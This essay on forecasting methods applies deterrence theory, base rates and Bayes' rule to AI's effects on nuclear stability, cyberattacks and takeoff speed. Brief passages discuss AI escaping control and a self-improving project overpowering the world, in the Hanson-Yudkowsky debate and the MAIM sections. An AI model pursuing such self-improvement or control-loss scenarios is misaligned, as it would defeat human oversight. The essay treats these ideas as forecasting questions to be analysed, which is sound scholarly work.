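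Forecast horizon can't explain the apparent fall in accuracy, since the political forecasts had shorter horizons than the military ones. If the scores were comparable, the shorter horizons would make the difference more striking. But political forecasters may look worse partly because they faced harder questions. The forecasters of the 1990s chose what to write about and could pick technologies already in development, whereas tournament organisers usually choose questions whose answers seem open. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability *p* of each event can expect a Brier score no better than *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for even chances and about 0.05 for events with a 95% chance.

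A long chain of steps makes any particular story about AI and war less likely, because each step can fail, but forecasts of the final outcome aren't necessarily less accurate. If a strategic upheaval needs five uncertain steps, a forecaster can score well by saying that it probably won't happen, and will be wrong only in the rare case that matters most to a defence ministry. The recent AI forecasts fit this pattern. People did badly on benchmarks, which are at the start of the chain, and well on national employment, which is near the end and had changed little.

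A fair test would have the same people forecast several steps over the same period and would score each step against a simple baseline. Kott and Perconti's five sources could supply part of this test because they also contain predictions of how armies would fight in 2020, which researchers could score alongside the 81 statements about technology. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay allows a similar comparison. Its forecasts of technology were accurate and its forecasts of social effects were mostly wrong, but they come from only one person.

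The few long-range tests of security forecasts suggest that expertise improves forecasts on some subjects more than on others. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. One plausible reason is that building a bomb takes a state years of industrial work that specialists can follow, whereas a border can change within weeks of a government's collapse.

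## Deriving strategic effects from premises

No state has ever tried to destroy another's nuclear arsenal in a surprise attack. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will make such an attack more likely therefore has no past attempts to count and no trend to extend, and can only deduce an answer from what the technology does and what governments want.

A deduction can fail because it is invalid, meaning that its premises could all be true and its conclusion false, or because it is valid but starts from a false premise. Admiral Chester Nimitz gave an example in October 1945, when he told an audience in Washington that people had so far found a counterweapon or defence against every weapon. Many took this to mean that people would also find one against the atomic bomb. That conclusion follows from the premises that every weapon eventually meets a defence and that the bomb is a weapon.

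The strategist Bernard Brodie rejected the premise in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946). He pointed out that after five centuries of firearms nobody had found an adequate answer to the bullet, and that people had come to call a defence successful if it merely reduced the damage. On 28 August 1944, 101 German flying bombs approached England and the defenders shot down 97, their best result of the campaign. If the four that reached London had carried atomic warheads, nobody there would have called the defence a success. The premise was plausible only if "defence" meant reducing the damage, but the conclusion needed a much stronger sense of the word. This change of meaning made the argument invalid, even though each sentence sounded true.

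### Brodie on the atomic bomb

Brodie listed what he took to be the bomb's basic properties as numbered postulates, then deduced how it would change war. He postulated that one to ten bombs could destroy any city, and that no adequate defence existed or was likely. He also postulated that bombers on one-way flights could carry the weapon from any great power to any other, and that a stronger air force would not guarantee safety.

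Many people thought such facts showed that the bomb favoured the attacker. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed it, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, answered that this relied on the unstated assumption that the attacker need not fear retaliation. If the victim can hit back, the attacker loses its own cities, and no victory is worth that loss. If this one premise changes, the same facts imply that the bomb discourages aggression. Brodie concluded that the main purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be "to avert them".

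Brodie's premises held up well. Hydrogen bombs, first exploded in 1952, and intercontinental missiles, deployed later that decade, made cities easier to destroy and attacks harder to stop. He expected other powers to need five to ten years to produce bombs in quantity, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, but his conclusion didn't depend on the date. *Book Analysis* (Homrig, 1988), a study for a US Air Force college, found that every administration from Truman's to Reagan's based its nuclear policy on retaliation. This is only partly a successful forecast, because Brodie was also advising governments what to do.

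### Schelling on stability

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked when the threat of retaliation can be relied on. He distinguished a balance in which either side can destroy the other from one in which each can do so even if the other strikes first. Two gunfighters in a Western are in the first situation. Each can kill the other, but whoever shoots first survives, so each has a reason to shoot simply because the other has one too. A nuclear balance is stable only if neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

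These premises lead to some odd conclusions. A missile that can hit only cities is less dangerous to peace than one accurate enough to hit other missiles. A state should be glad if its rival's submarines are safe. Its navy still has to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the rival finds a way first, but Schelling suggested hoping that the search would fail.

He also showed that a treaty allowing more missiles could be safer than one allowing fewer. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the state has *N* missiles and the attacker fires *k* at each, about *N*/2ᵏ survive. To leave only 100, the attacker must fire *k* = log₂(*N*/100) missiles at each target, or *N* × *k* in total.

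| Missiles allowed to each side | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | half | 200 |
| 400 | three-quarters | 800 |
| 800 | seven-eighths | 2,400 |

An attacker would already have almost enough while obeying a treaty limit of 200, but would have to cheat on an enormous scale if the limit were 800.

Schelling warned that the model was too simple to justify an arms race, and one of its premises soon failed. In the 1970s both superpowers fitted missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. With three warheads each, 800 missiles carry the 2,400 that an attacker needs, so the higher limit no longer protects anyone. Schelling (2005) had noted in a 1960 essay, reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, that this kind of analysis quickly goes out of date. Both sides may welcome a satellite because it warns of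 attack, then a year later see it as a way to choose targets for an attack.

### The hidden-missile argument

People who worry that AI will expose hidden missiles are reasoning in much the same way. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI improves the detection of hidden missiles.
2. Better detection becomes continuous tracking.
3. Hiding does not improve as fast.
4. Leaders trust the result.
5. A vulnerable nuclear force makes war or coercion more likely.

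If all five are true, AI makes war or coercion more likely.

Hiding matters more than it used to because fixed missiles have become easier to destroy. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about 90% by the time they wrote. Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead hits or misses independently. About 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about two at the later rate.

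Lieber and Press also give the best support for the first premise. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and it processes their data much faster. AI could improve the processing further. Horowitz describes Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort to train software to outperform people at tracking tasks.

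The best objection to the first premise comes from *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains that sensors can be faulty and enemies can plant false reports, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore. More data can't supply that theory, because the new data could be unreliable too. This is a good reason to reject promises that AI will reveal everything on a battlefield. But the first premise requires only an improvement, and it is probably the safest of the five.

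### From detection to tracking

According to Lieber and Press, the United States continuously trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during periods of the Cold War, without anything like today's AI. Submarines from some countries also must pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, where a rival could place sensors in advance.

Horowitz doubts that tracking will become reliable enough to support an attack. Underwater drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but they have little room for batteries, and signals travel poorly through water. Covering even a known choke point would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI. On land, a missile truck may move before the attacking forces receive its position and their weapons arrive. The attacker also has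 to find every launcher at once. If it has an independent 95% chance of locating each of ten launchers, it has only about a 60% chance of finding all ten.

Geist adds an objection from computer science. Suppose sensors pick up ten vessels in one sweep and ten in the next, and software has to decide which are the same. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to pair them. A third sweep raises the number of combinations to about 13 trillion. Fast methods can find the best match between two sweeps, but with three or more, no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the number of vessels grows.

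Lin points out that the result concerns the worst case, which real seas may rarely produce, and that software can look for a nearly optimal answer, which often takes far less computing. The mathematics therefore rules out a guarantee of perfect tracking, but a navy could do without one. Horowitz's objections about batteries and communications are more serious, though engineers might overcome them in time.

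### Hiders also have AI

Lieber and Press write that hiding forces is now harder than ever. They expect the most powerful countries to keep their forces safe and weaker countries, which have smaller arsenals, to struggle to do so.

Geist thinks AI will help the hider more than the seeker. Lin explains that a state knows its own submarines and missile trucks better than any rival does, and can test decoys and other countermeasures against a simulated attack. The attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet. The review in Insight Turkey describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine faked radio signals, AI-generated images and physical objects designed to fool image-recognition software. Much of the technology that could find a submarine could also fabricate evidence of one.

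His case is strongest for a rich state that learns of the danger early. A poor state may be unable to afford convincing decoys, and a state that doesn't know its submarines are being followed has no reason to deploy decoys. The third premise could therefore be false for Russia and true for North Korea.

If Geist is right and we replace the third premise with "AI improves hiding faster than it improves finding", then missiles become safer, leaders have less reason to strike first, and AI makes war less likely. If hiding only keeps pace with finding, the argument gives no reason to expect either more danger or less.

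### Trusting the result

Leaders might trust a tracking system more than it deserves. Horowitz describes experiments in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than people who had no aid. Those with the aid missed events that the computer failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*.

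The stakes in a nuclear attack are much greater, which should make leaders more careful. Horowitz argues that so much could go wrong, especially against an enemy trying to hide, that an attacker would probably hesitate. Soldiers can also be too suspicious of machines. In a survey from almost a decade ago, troops preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities.

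The fourth premise is easier to satisfy if it concerns the potential victim's leaders. An attacker has to believe that its system has found nearly everything, whereas the potential victim's government only has to think it might have. That government can't inspect the system or learn its error rate, so even a poor system could frighten it.

### When a vulnerable force leads to war

The fifth premise can be tested with a simple model. Let *q* be a government's estimate of the probability that its rival is about to attack, and *r* the probability that the rival could still retaliate after a first strike. Suppose a nuclear attack on the government's country would cause the same loss *D* in either case. Waiting then costs *qD* on average, and striking first costs *rD*. A government that cares about nothing else strikes first if

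q > r

If the probability of retaliation, *r*, is 95%, the government has to be almost certain that an attack is coming to justify striking first. If tracking reduces *r* to 10%, it only has to believe that an attack is 15% likely. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether such suspicions could reinforce each other, as each side worries that the other will attack out of fear.

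*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. Brodie similarly wrote that retaliation need not be certain if there is a good chance of it. In the model, this view holds in peacetime, when a government may put *q*, the chance of an imminent attack, at far below 1%, so a 10% risk of retaliation still deters it. Deterrence weakens in a crisis or a conventional war, when *q* rises. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that deterring nuclear use during conventional wars will be much harder than most analysts believe.

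The Soviet case fits both views. The United States did not attack when it was trailing all the Soviet submarines at sea, but the Soviet Union also had hundreds of missiles on land, so *r* remained high.

In the model, if only one state can track its rival's missiles, *r* falls for that state alone. The rival has little to gain from striking first because it would still face almost certain retaliation. It is more likely to raise its alert level or prepare to launch as soon as it detects an attack. This casts doubt on the common claim that a state whose missiles become vulnerable will rush to fire them.

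Horowitz argues that the less confidence governments have in their second-strike forces, the more willing they will be to accept automation that is fast but unreliable. Russia has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, while the United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan may also be relatively tempted by automation. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a malfunction. If a government automated its warning system out of fear, there might be no officer to catch such an error.

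This is another way AI could lead to war, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a tracking system enough to attack. Horowitz presents it as a hypothesis to be tested against future evidence. He also notes that uncrewed submarines able to stay at sea for months could make a small arsenal safer and its owner more confident.

### How the probabilities combine

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the five premises a probability of 0.8. If they are independent, the probability that all five are true is

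0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A reader who finds each premise likely may be surprised that the whole argument probably fails. People often forget to combine the probabilities, and a detailed story can make this error worse because it sounds more believable with each added step.

Multiplying the five numbers can also be a mistake, because premises are often related. The general rule is to multiply the probability of the first premise by the probability of the second *given the first*, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. If the first premise has a probability of 0.8 and each later one has a probability of 0.95 given those before it, the result is

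0.8 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.65

This is almost twice as high. Some of the hidden-missile premises do support each other in this way. Tracking is more likely to work if AI is extremely good at detection, and leaders are more likely to trust a system that has tracked submarines for years.

But a relationship between premises can also lower their combined probability. The better a rival's detection becomes, the harder a state will work to hide its missiles. If this reduces the probability of the third premise, given the first two, to 0.4 and the other figures stay the same, the combined probability is about 0.27, lower than if the premises were independent.

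If five premises each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on how the premises are related. It is 0.8 if they are always true or false together. If exactly one is false in every possible case, each premise can still be true 80% of the time, but the probability that all five are true is zero.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get roughly 2%. Trump won, and a 2% event can happen, but the method was doubtful from the start because a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that will help him in the later ones. Splitting an argument into more steps makes this error worse. Someone who divides "tracking works" into ten steps and gives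 each a 90% chance gets 35%, even if they would have given the undivided claim 80%.

The probability that all the premises are true is a minimum for the probability of the conclusion, which could be true for other reasons. If that minimum is 0.33, and there is a 10% chance that AI makes war more likely in some other way when the argument fails, the conclusion has a probability of 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.40. For example, AI could make war more likely through the automated warning systems that worry Horowitz.

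### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the logic of deterrence to AI development. If one state is close to building *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals face two dangers. The state could use the AI to dominate them, or it could lose control of the AI, and they could all suffer a catastrophe. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, beginning with covert interference and going as far as bombing data centres. Since every state can foresee this sabotage, none tries to build superintelligence.

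Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe the leading AI powers are already in it. To make it more stable, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities, allow some inspection and spell out how they would escalate.

The argument that rivals can deter a state from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage depends on at least four premises. A lead in AI must be decisive, rivals must notice the attempt in time, they must be able to stop it, and the leading state must believe that they would. If AI improves gradually, the first premise is doubtful. The threat of sabotage is doubtful too, because in Pruet and colleagues' model the lagging state is then better off waiting.

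In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether rivals could see enough of each other's progress to know when to act, and whether sabotage would do enough damage. Visibility does look like a weak point, since even METR needed weeks of inside access to estimate Anthropic's speedup. Spies might learn as much, but a government would need great confidence in their reports before bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. The rival may also doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over a computing project.

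MAIM also reverses Schelling's condition for stability. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when neither side can destroy the other's missiles, whereas MAIM works only while each side can destroy the other's data centres. The leading state can escape the threat by burying its computers or spreading them over many sites. A state with secure missiles can wait until after an attack to retaliate, but a saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds. If it doesn't know how close the project is to success, it has a reason to strike early, like Schelling's gunfighters.

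Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They may be right that the alternatives are worse. That would be a reason for governments to try to make MAIM work, but it would not make any of the four premises more likely to be true.

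## Combining premises with evidence

A forecaster who asks whether AI will give cyberattackers a lasting advantage can reason from premises and check them against events, because people count cyberattacks every month. There is no similar record of attempts to destroy a nuclear arsenal. A lasting advantage in cyberattacks would affect the balance of power by letting weak states and criminal groups do serious harm to much stronger countries.

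Deduction shows which observations would matter. For example, if an attacker can use a software flaw only until someone repairs it, the speed of repairs matters as well as the number of flaws attackers find. But a theory of attack and defence can't show which side is ahead this year. Induction supplies the figures, such as how quickly companies usually make repairs, and can reveal that a premise is failing. However, a chart of rising attacks can't show by itself whether the rise will last.

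The claim also needs a definition of *lasting advantage*. Here it means that an attacker whose budget is the same fraction of the defender's in both years will succeed more often in 2031 than in 2025.

### Outside and inside views

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members, including an expert on curricula, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish the book.

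The expert's second answer used the *outside view*, which starts from a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome in a chosen set of similar past cases, called the *reference class*. The team's estimate used the *inside view*, which starts from the mechanism of the case at hand, such as how many chapters remain and how fast the authors write.

The outside view accounts for setbacks that planners don't think to list, such as illnesses, quarrels and lost funding, because past cases already include them. It also restrains people who find their own reasoning persuasive. In Tetlock's study, simple statistical rules beat the average expert. But a base rate is useful only if the causes that produced the past cases still operate. Nimitz took the outside view of the atomic bomb, but Brodie's inside view proved better because the bomb had changed what a defence had to achieve.

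For cyberattacks, one possible reference class is earlier tools that automated the search for security holes. In 1995 two researchers released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses. Many people expected a wave of break-ins, but system administrators ran the program too, and the wave didn't come. In an invented example, an analyst collects ten such tools and judges that three left attackers better off years later, so her base rate for a lasting attacker advantage is 0.30.

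### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of comparison

The best-known argument about reference classes for AI took place on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed over whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it would overpower the rest of the world.

Hanson compared advanced AI with earlier accelerations in economic growth. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years after farming spread, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up about 250-fold the first time and 65-fold the second. Another jump of that size would leave the economy doubling every three weeks to three months. Hanson's outside view thus allowed for very fast change, but he doubted that a single project would keep the gains, because in the earlier accelerations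 ideas leaked, people traded, and many groups grew together.

Yudkowsky preferred a comparison with the evolution of human intelligence. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains in most respects, yet a few million more years of evolution, a short time by evolutionary standards, produced a species that dominates all the others. He objected that neither farmers nor factory owners had redesigned their own brains, whereas an AI might redesign its own. He accepted that the outside view works well for repeated tasks such as writing textbooks, but argued that for something new, people have to reason from causes and draw only rough qualitative conclusions.

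Hanson replied that we should trust a theory when it has explained many familiar cases, and that Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improvement had not done so. This is a serious objection, but Hanson's own class contained only two or three events, and he too needed a theory to explain why growth was the feature that mattered. They disagree mainly about whether AI progress depends on many small contributions from many places or on a few insights that one project could keep to itself. Several states will probably stay near the frontier if Hanson is right, while one could gain a decisive lead if Yudkowsky is right.

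Events so far fit parts of both views. METR estimates that AI help accounts for most of the recent speedup at Anthropic, which is evidence of the feedback Yudkowsky emphasised. But models from two rival companies hold the top two places on Epoch AI's index. This fits Hanson's view that gains spread, although a decisive lead could still emerge later.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) offer a mechanism for the cyberattack claim in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One example is the search for *zero days*, flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not.

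Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random. The chance that the defenders have missed any particular flaw is (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the expected number of zero days is

E[S] = A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither side has found everything. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the result rises and then falls.

| Flaws each side finds | Chance defenders missed a given flaw | Attacker's zero days |
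|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, the improvement helps attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. They also find the pattern in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in the line and large ones can hold all of it.

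Growth in both attack and defence eventually favours defenders only if they can cover every route of attack. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. If ten missiles arrive, two get through on average, and if 100 arrive, 20 do. The ship never reaches the phase in which defenders gain the advantage, because interceptors would get in each other's way if it fired enough to fill the sky.

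The software model rests on assumptions that an analyst can examine one at a time.

- *The two sides' discoveries are unrelated.* If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.
- *No new flaws appear.* Programmers keep writing software, and AI helps them write more of it. If the total grows so fast that each side only ever finds a quarter of the flaws, the number of zero days grows in step with the total and never falls.
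- *A flaw is harmless once defenders find it.* In practice somebody has to install the repair.

The last assumption matters a great deal. If defenders repair only a fraction *f* of the flaws they find, the number an attacker can use becomes *A*(*N* − *fD*)/*N*. With equal effort and *f* = 0.8, usable flaws in the 100-flaw system peak at about 31 and fall to 20 once both sides have found everything. If *f* is 0.5 or less, usable flaws never fall, and attackers keep their advantage however good the defenders' tools become.

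A forecaster using this deduction would therefore look for the rate of new flaws, the fraction that defenders repair, and the overlap between the two sides' discoveries. In the model, the overlap equals *D*/*N*, which shows how far along the curve the contest is. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a stockpile of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. That suggests a position far to the left on the curve, where better tools help attackers, though the estimate comes from before AI could do much of the searching.

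### The attacks of autumn 2026

By the autumn, defenders had clearly begun to find more flaws. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

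Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, which directs AI agents to search a target exhaustively and cheaply. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

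These attacks are therefore weak evidence about zero days. They are more relevant to *f*, the fraction of known weaknesses that organisations repair. The remedies exist and are often cheap, so organisations could quickly reduce the attackers' gains. But the same remedies existed before September, and many organisations hadn't applied them. The sample may also be skewed. Martin notes that today's tools are easy to detect, so the NCSC is more likely to have seen crude attacks than stealthy ones that good practice might not stop.

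NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, so the two sides may not benefit equally. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an AI agent fails nine times in ten, whereas a hospital can't let an agent shut down its records system even once. In the 100-flaw model, if attackers go from finding 20 flaws to 60 while defenders go from 20 to 30, the number of zero days rises from 16 to 42.

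Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission published a table of monthly numbers in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access.

| Period in 2026 | Reports received |
|---|---|
| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
| September | 303 |
| 1–16 October | 830 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's. By mid-October the year's total had reached 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The count may be too low because it leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, as Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) points out.

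However, one attack can produce several reports. The Personal Information Protection Commission warns that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. A break-in at one cloud provider can also affect many customers. On 13 November, one attack on a shared service led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each had filed a report, that attack would have produced more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October.

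Even if 500 of October's 830 reports had come from one attack, the other 330 would still amount to about twice September's daily rate. So there was probably a real surge, but its size is uncertain. How much of it AI caused is even less certain, because *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI tools.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

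odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Even dramatic evidence should not change our confidence in the claim if it is equally likely either way, because its ratio is 1.

The analyst with the ten earlier tools starts with a probability of 0.30, her *prior*, that AI gives attackers a lasting advantage. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Suppose she thinks a surge like this autumn's had a 90% chance of happening if AI does give attackers that advantage, and a 45% chance if it doesn't. The ratio of those chances is 2, so the odds double to about 0.86, and the new probability is 0.86/1.86, or about 0.46.

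The 45% needs rechecking because "no lasting advantage" covers two quite different futures, one in which AI never helps attackers much and another in which it helps them for a few years until defenders catch up. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the second future begins with a surge, just as a lasting advantage does. This table lists the two futures separately, again with invented numbers.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a surge by now | Prior × chance | Probability after the surge |
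|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting advantage | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Temporary advantage | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| No real advantage | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.83. The surge nearly rules out the possibility that AI gives attackers no real advantage, but it barely changes the relative odds of the other two possibilities. For the claim about a *lasting* advantage, the likelihood ratio is only 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1, so the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.33 instead of to 0.46. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at least in the short term. Someone who agrees with him should have expected the surge and has little reason to revise a long-term forecast.

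Other evidence could separate the two hypotheses. If well-run organisations started to suffer as many breaches as careless ones, that would suggest that good practice no longer works. If the analyst thought such a change four times as likely under a lasting advantage as otherwise, seeing it would raise her probability of a lasting advantage from 0.33 to about 0.66. A fall in successful attacks while attackers' tools kept improving would lower it.

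The British and Japanese reports also aren't independent evidence, because the same freely available attack tools may have caused both rises. If the analyst gave each report a ratio of 2 and multiplied, she would reach a probability of 0.63. But once she knows about the rise in Britain, a rise in Japan is much less surprising under every hypothesis, so the second ratio should be close to 1.

### Davidson's takeoff model

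Some forecasters combine the mechanism and the measurements in one computer model. A prominent example is *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. A short takeoff would give rivals and regulators little time to respond.

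The model works as a loop:

1. Developers spend more on training, and chips and algorithms improve. Together these raise *effective compute*, the amount of computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. More effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of tasks.
3. AI that does more tasks speeds up the economy and research on chips and algorithms.
4. Faster research raises effective compute further, and the loop repeats.

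Davidson could take some inputs from data, including past improvements in chips and algorithms and the amount of research that produced them. Nobody could measure how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. His central guess, based on indirect evidence, was a factor of about 10,000. He gave takeoff roughly a 50% chance of lasting less than three years and a 25% chance of lasting less than one.

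In a much simplified version, if the gap is *G* factors of ten and effective compute grows by *g* factors of ten a year, takeoff lasts *G*/*g* years. With tenfold growth a year and a gap of 10,000, that is four years. If growth could be anywhere from 8-fold to 12.5-fold a year, takeoff lasts between 3.6 and 4.4 years. If growth stays at tenfold but the gap could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000, takeoff lasts between two and six years. The range in this version comes mostly from the assumed size of the gap.

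AI could also speed up the research that improves it. If each factor of ten takes two-thirds as long as the one before, four years shrinks to 1 + 0.67 + 0.44 + 0.30, or about 2.4 years. But bottlenecks could weaken this feedback. Even if AI did 90% of research work instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the speedup to tenfold. Davidson's full model includes a setting for how much plentiful work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others, and people who disagree about that setting can get very different takeoffs from the same data.

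A good general test for a quantitative model, including the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, is to hold the data fixed and vary each assumption across the range that informed people accept, then do the reverse. If the assumptions change the answer more than the data do, the model is mainly a deduction. It may still be valuable, because it shows which quantity to measure next. For example, METR's estimate of how much AI help has sped up Anthropic's research is evidence about a part of the loop that Davidson could only guess at in 2023. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions run such tests on influential takeoff models, have critics challenge the core assumptions, and compare the predictions with what happens.

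### Errors that the arithmetic leaves in place

Suppose another analyst thinks earlier scanning tools are the wrong comparison. He looks instead at ten changes that connected more of the economy to the internet, and judges that seven left attackers better off, so his prior is 0.70. If he and the first analyst both apply Bayes' rule correctly with a likelihood ratio of 2, he reaches 0.82 and she reaches 0.46. A ratio of 100 would take them both above 0.97, but no evidence available today about the year 2031 is nearly that strong, so the choice of reference class still largely determines the forecast.

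Either analyst could have picked the class after deciding on the answer. They can make this harder by choosing the class before counting the outcomes and by publishing the results for several plausible classes. If the base rates are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.70, a reader learns more from all three than from whichever one the analyst prefers.

Bayes' rule also can't help with a possibility that nobody has listed. An analyst who considers only software flaws assigns zero probability to a future in which companies fix almost all of them and attackers use AI to trick employees into revealing their passwords. No evidence can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe list this kind of deception as a topic for future work, so their model gives no reason to expect defenders to eventually win there.

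An analyst can also use the same evidence to form a premise and to test it. For example, she might read about the autumn attacks, adopt the premise that defenders are slow to make repairs, and then cite the attacks as confirmation. The Japanese figures for the rest of the fiscal year would be a fairer test if she wrote down what she expected them to show before the commission published them.

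## How to state the assumptions behind a forecast

Suppose an analyst forecasts that AI will not endanger missile submarines before 2040, "assuming moderate progress in sensing". Nobody can show that she was wrong, because she hasn't said what counts as moderate. If a navy starts tracking its rival's submarines in 2036, she can say that progress was faster than she assumed, and if no navy does so before 2040, she can say she was right.

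A clearly stated assumption is specific enough for someone to show that it is false, and its author says which conclusion depends on it. For example, an analyst could assume that the distance at which acoustic sensors can detect a quiet submarine will no more than double by 2040, and add that her forecast would fail only if the distance grew tenfold. Readers then know how much room for error she has, and that her forecast needs only the weaker assumption that the distance grows less than tenfold.

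Forecasts of AI and war mostly depend on four kinds of assumption.

- *Definitions* settle what the words mean. A definition can't be false, but people can switch between two of them, as Nimitz's listeners did with "defence". The test is whether a word means the same thing in the premises and the conclusion.
- *Continuity of trends* means that a measured rate will hold until a stated date. An example is that METR's time horizons will keep doubling every 129 days until the end of 2028. New data can test this within months.
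- *Behaviour of actors* covers what governments, companies and enemies will do. Germany's naval planners misjudged Britain's behaviour before 1914.
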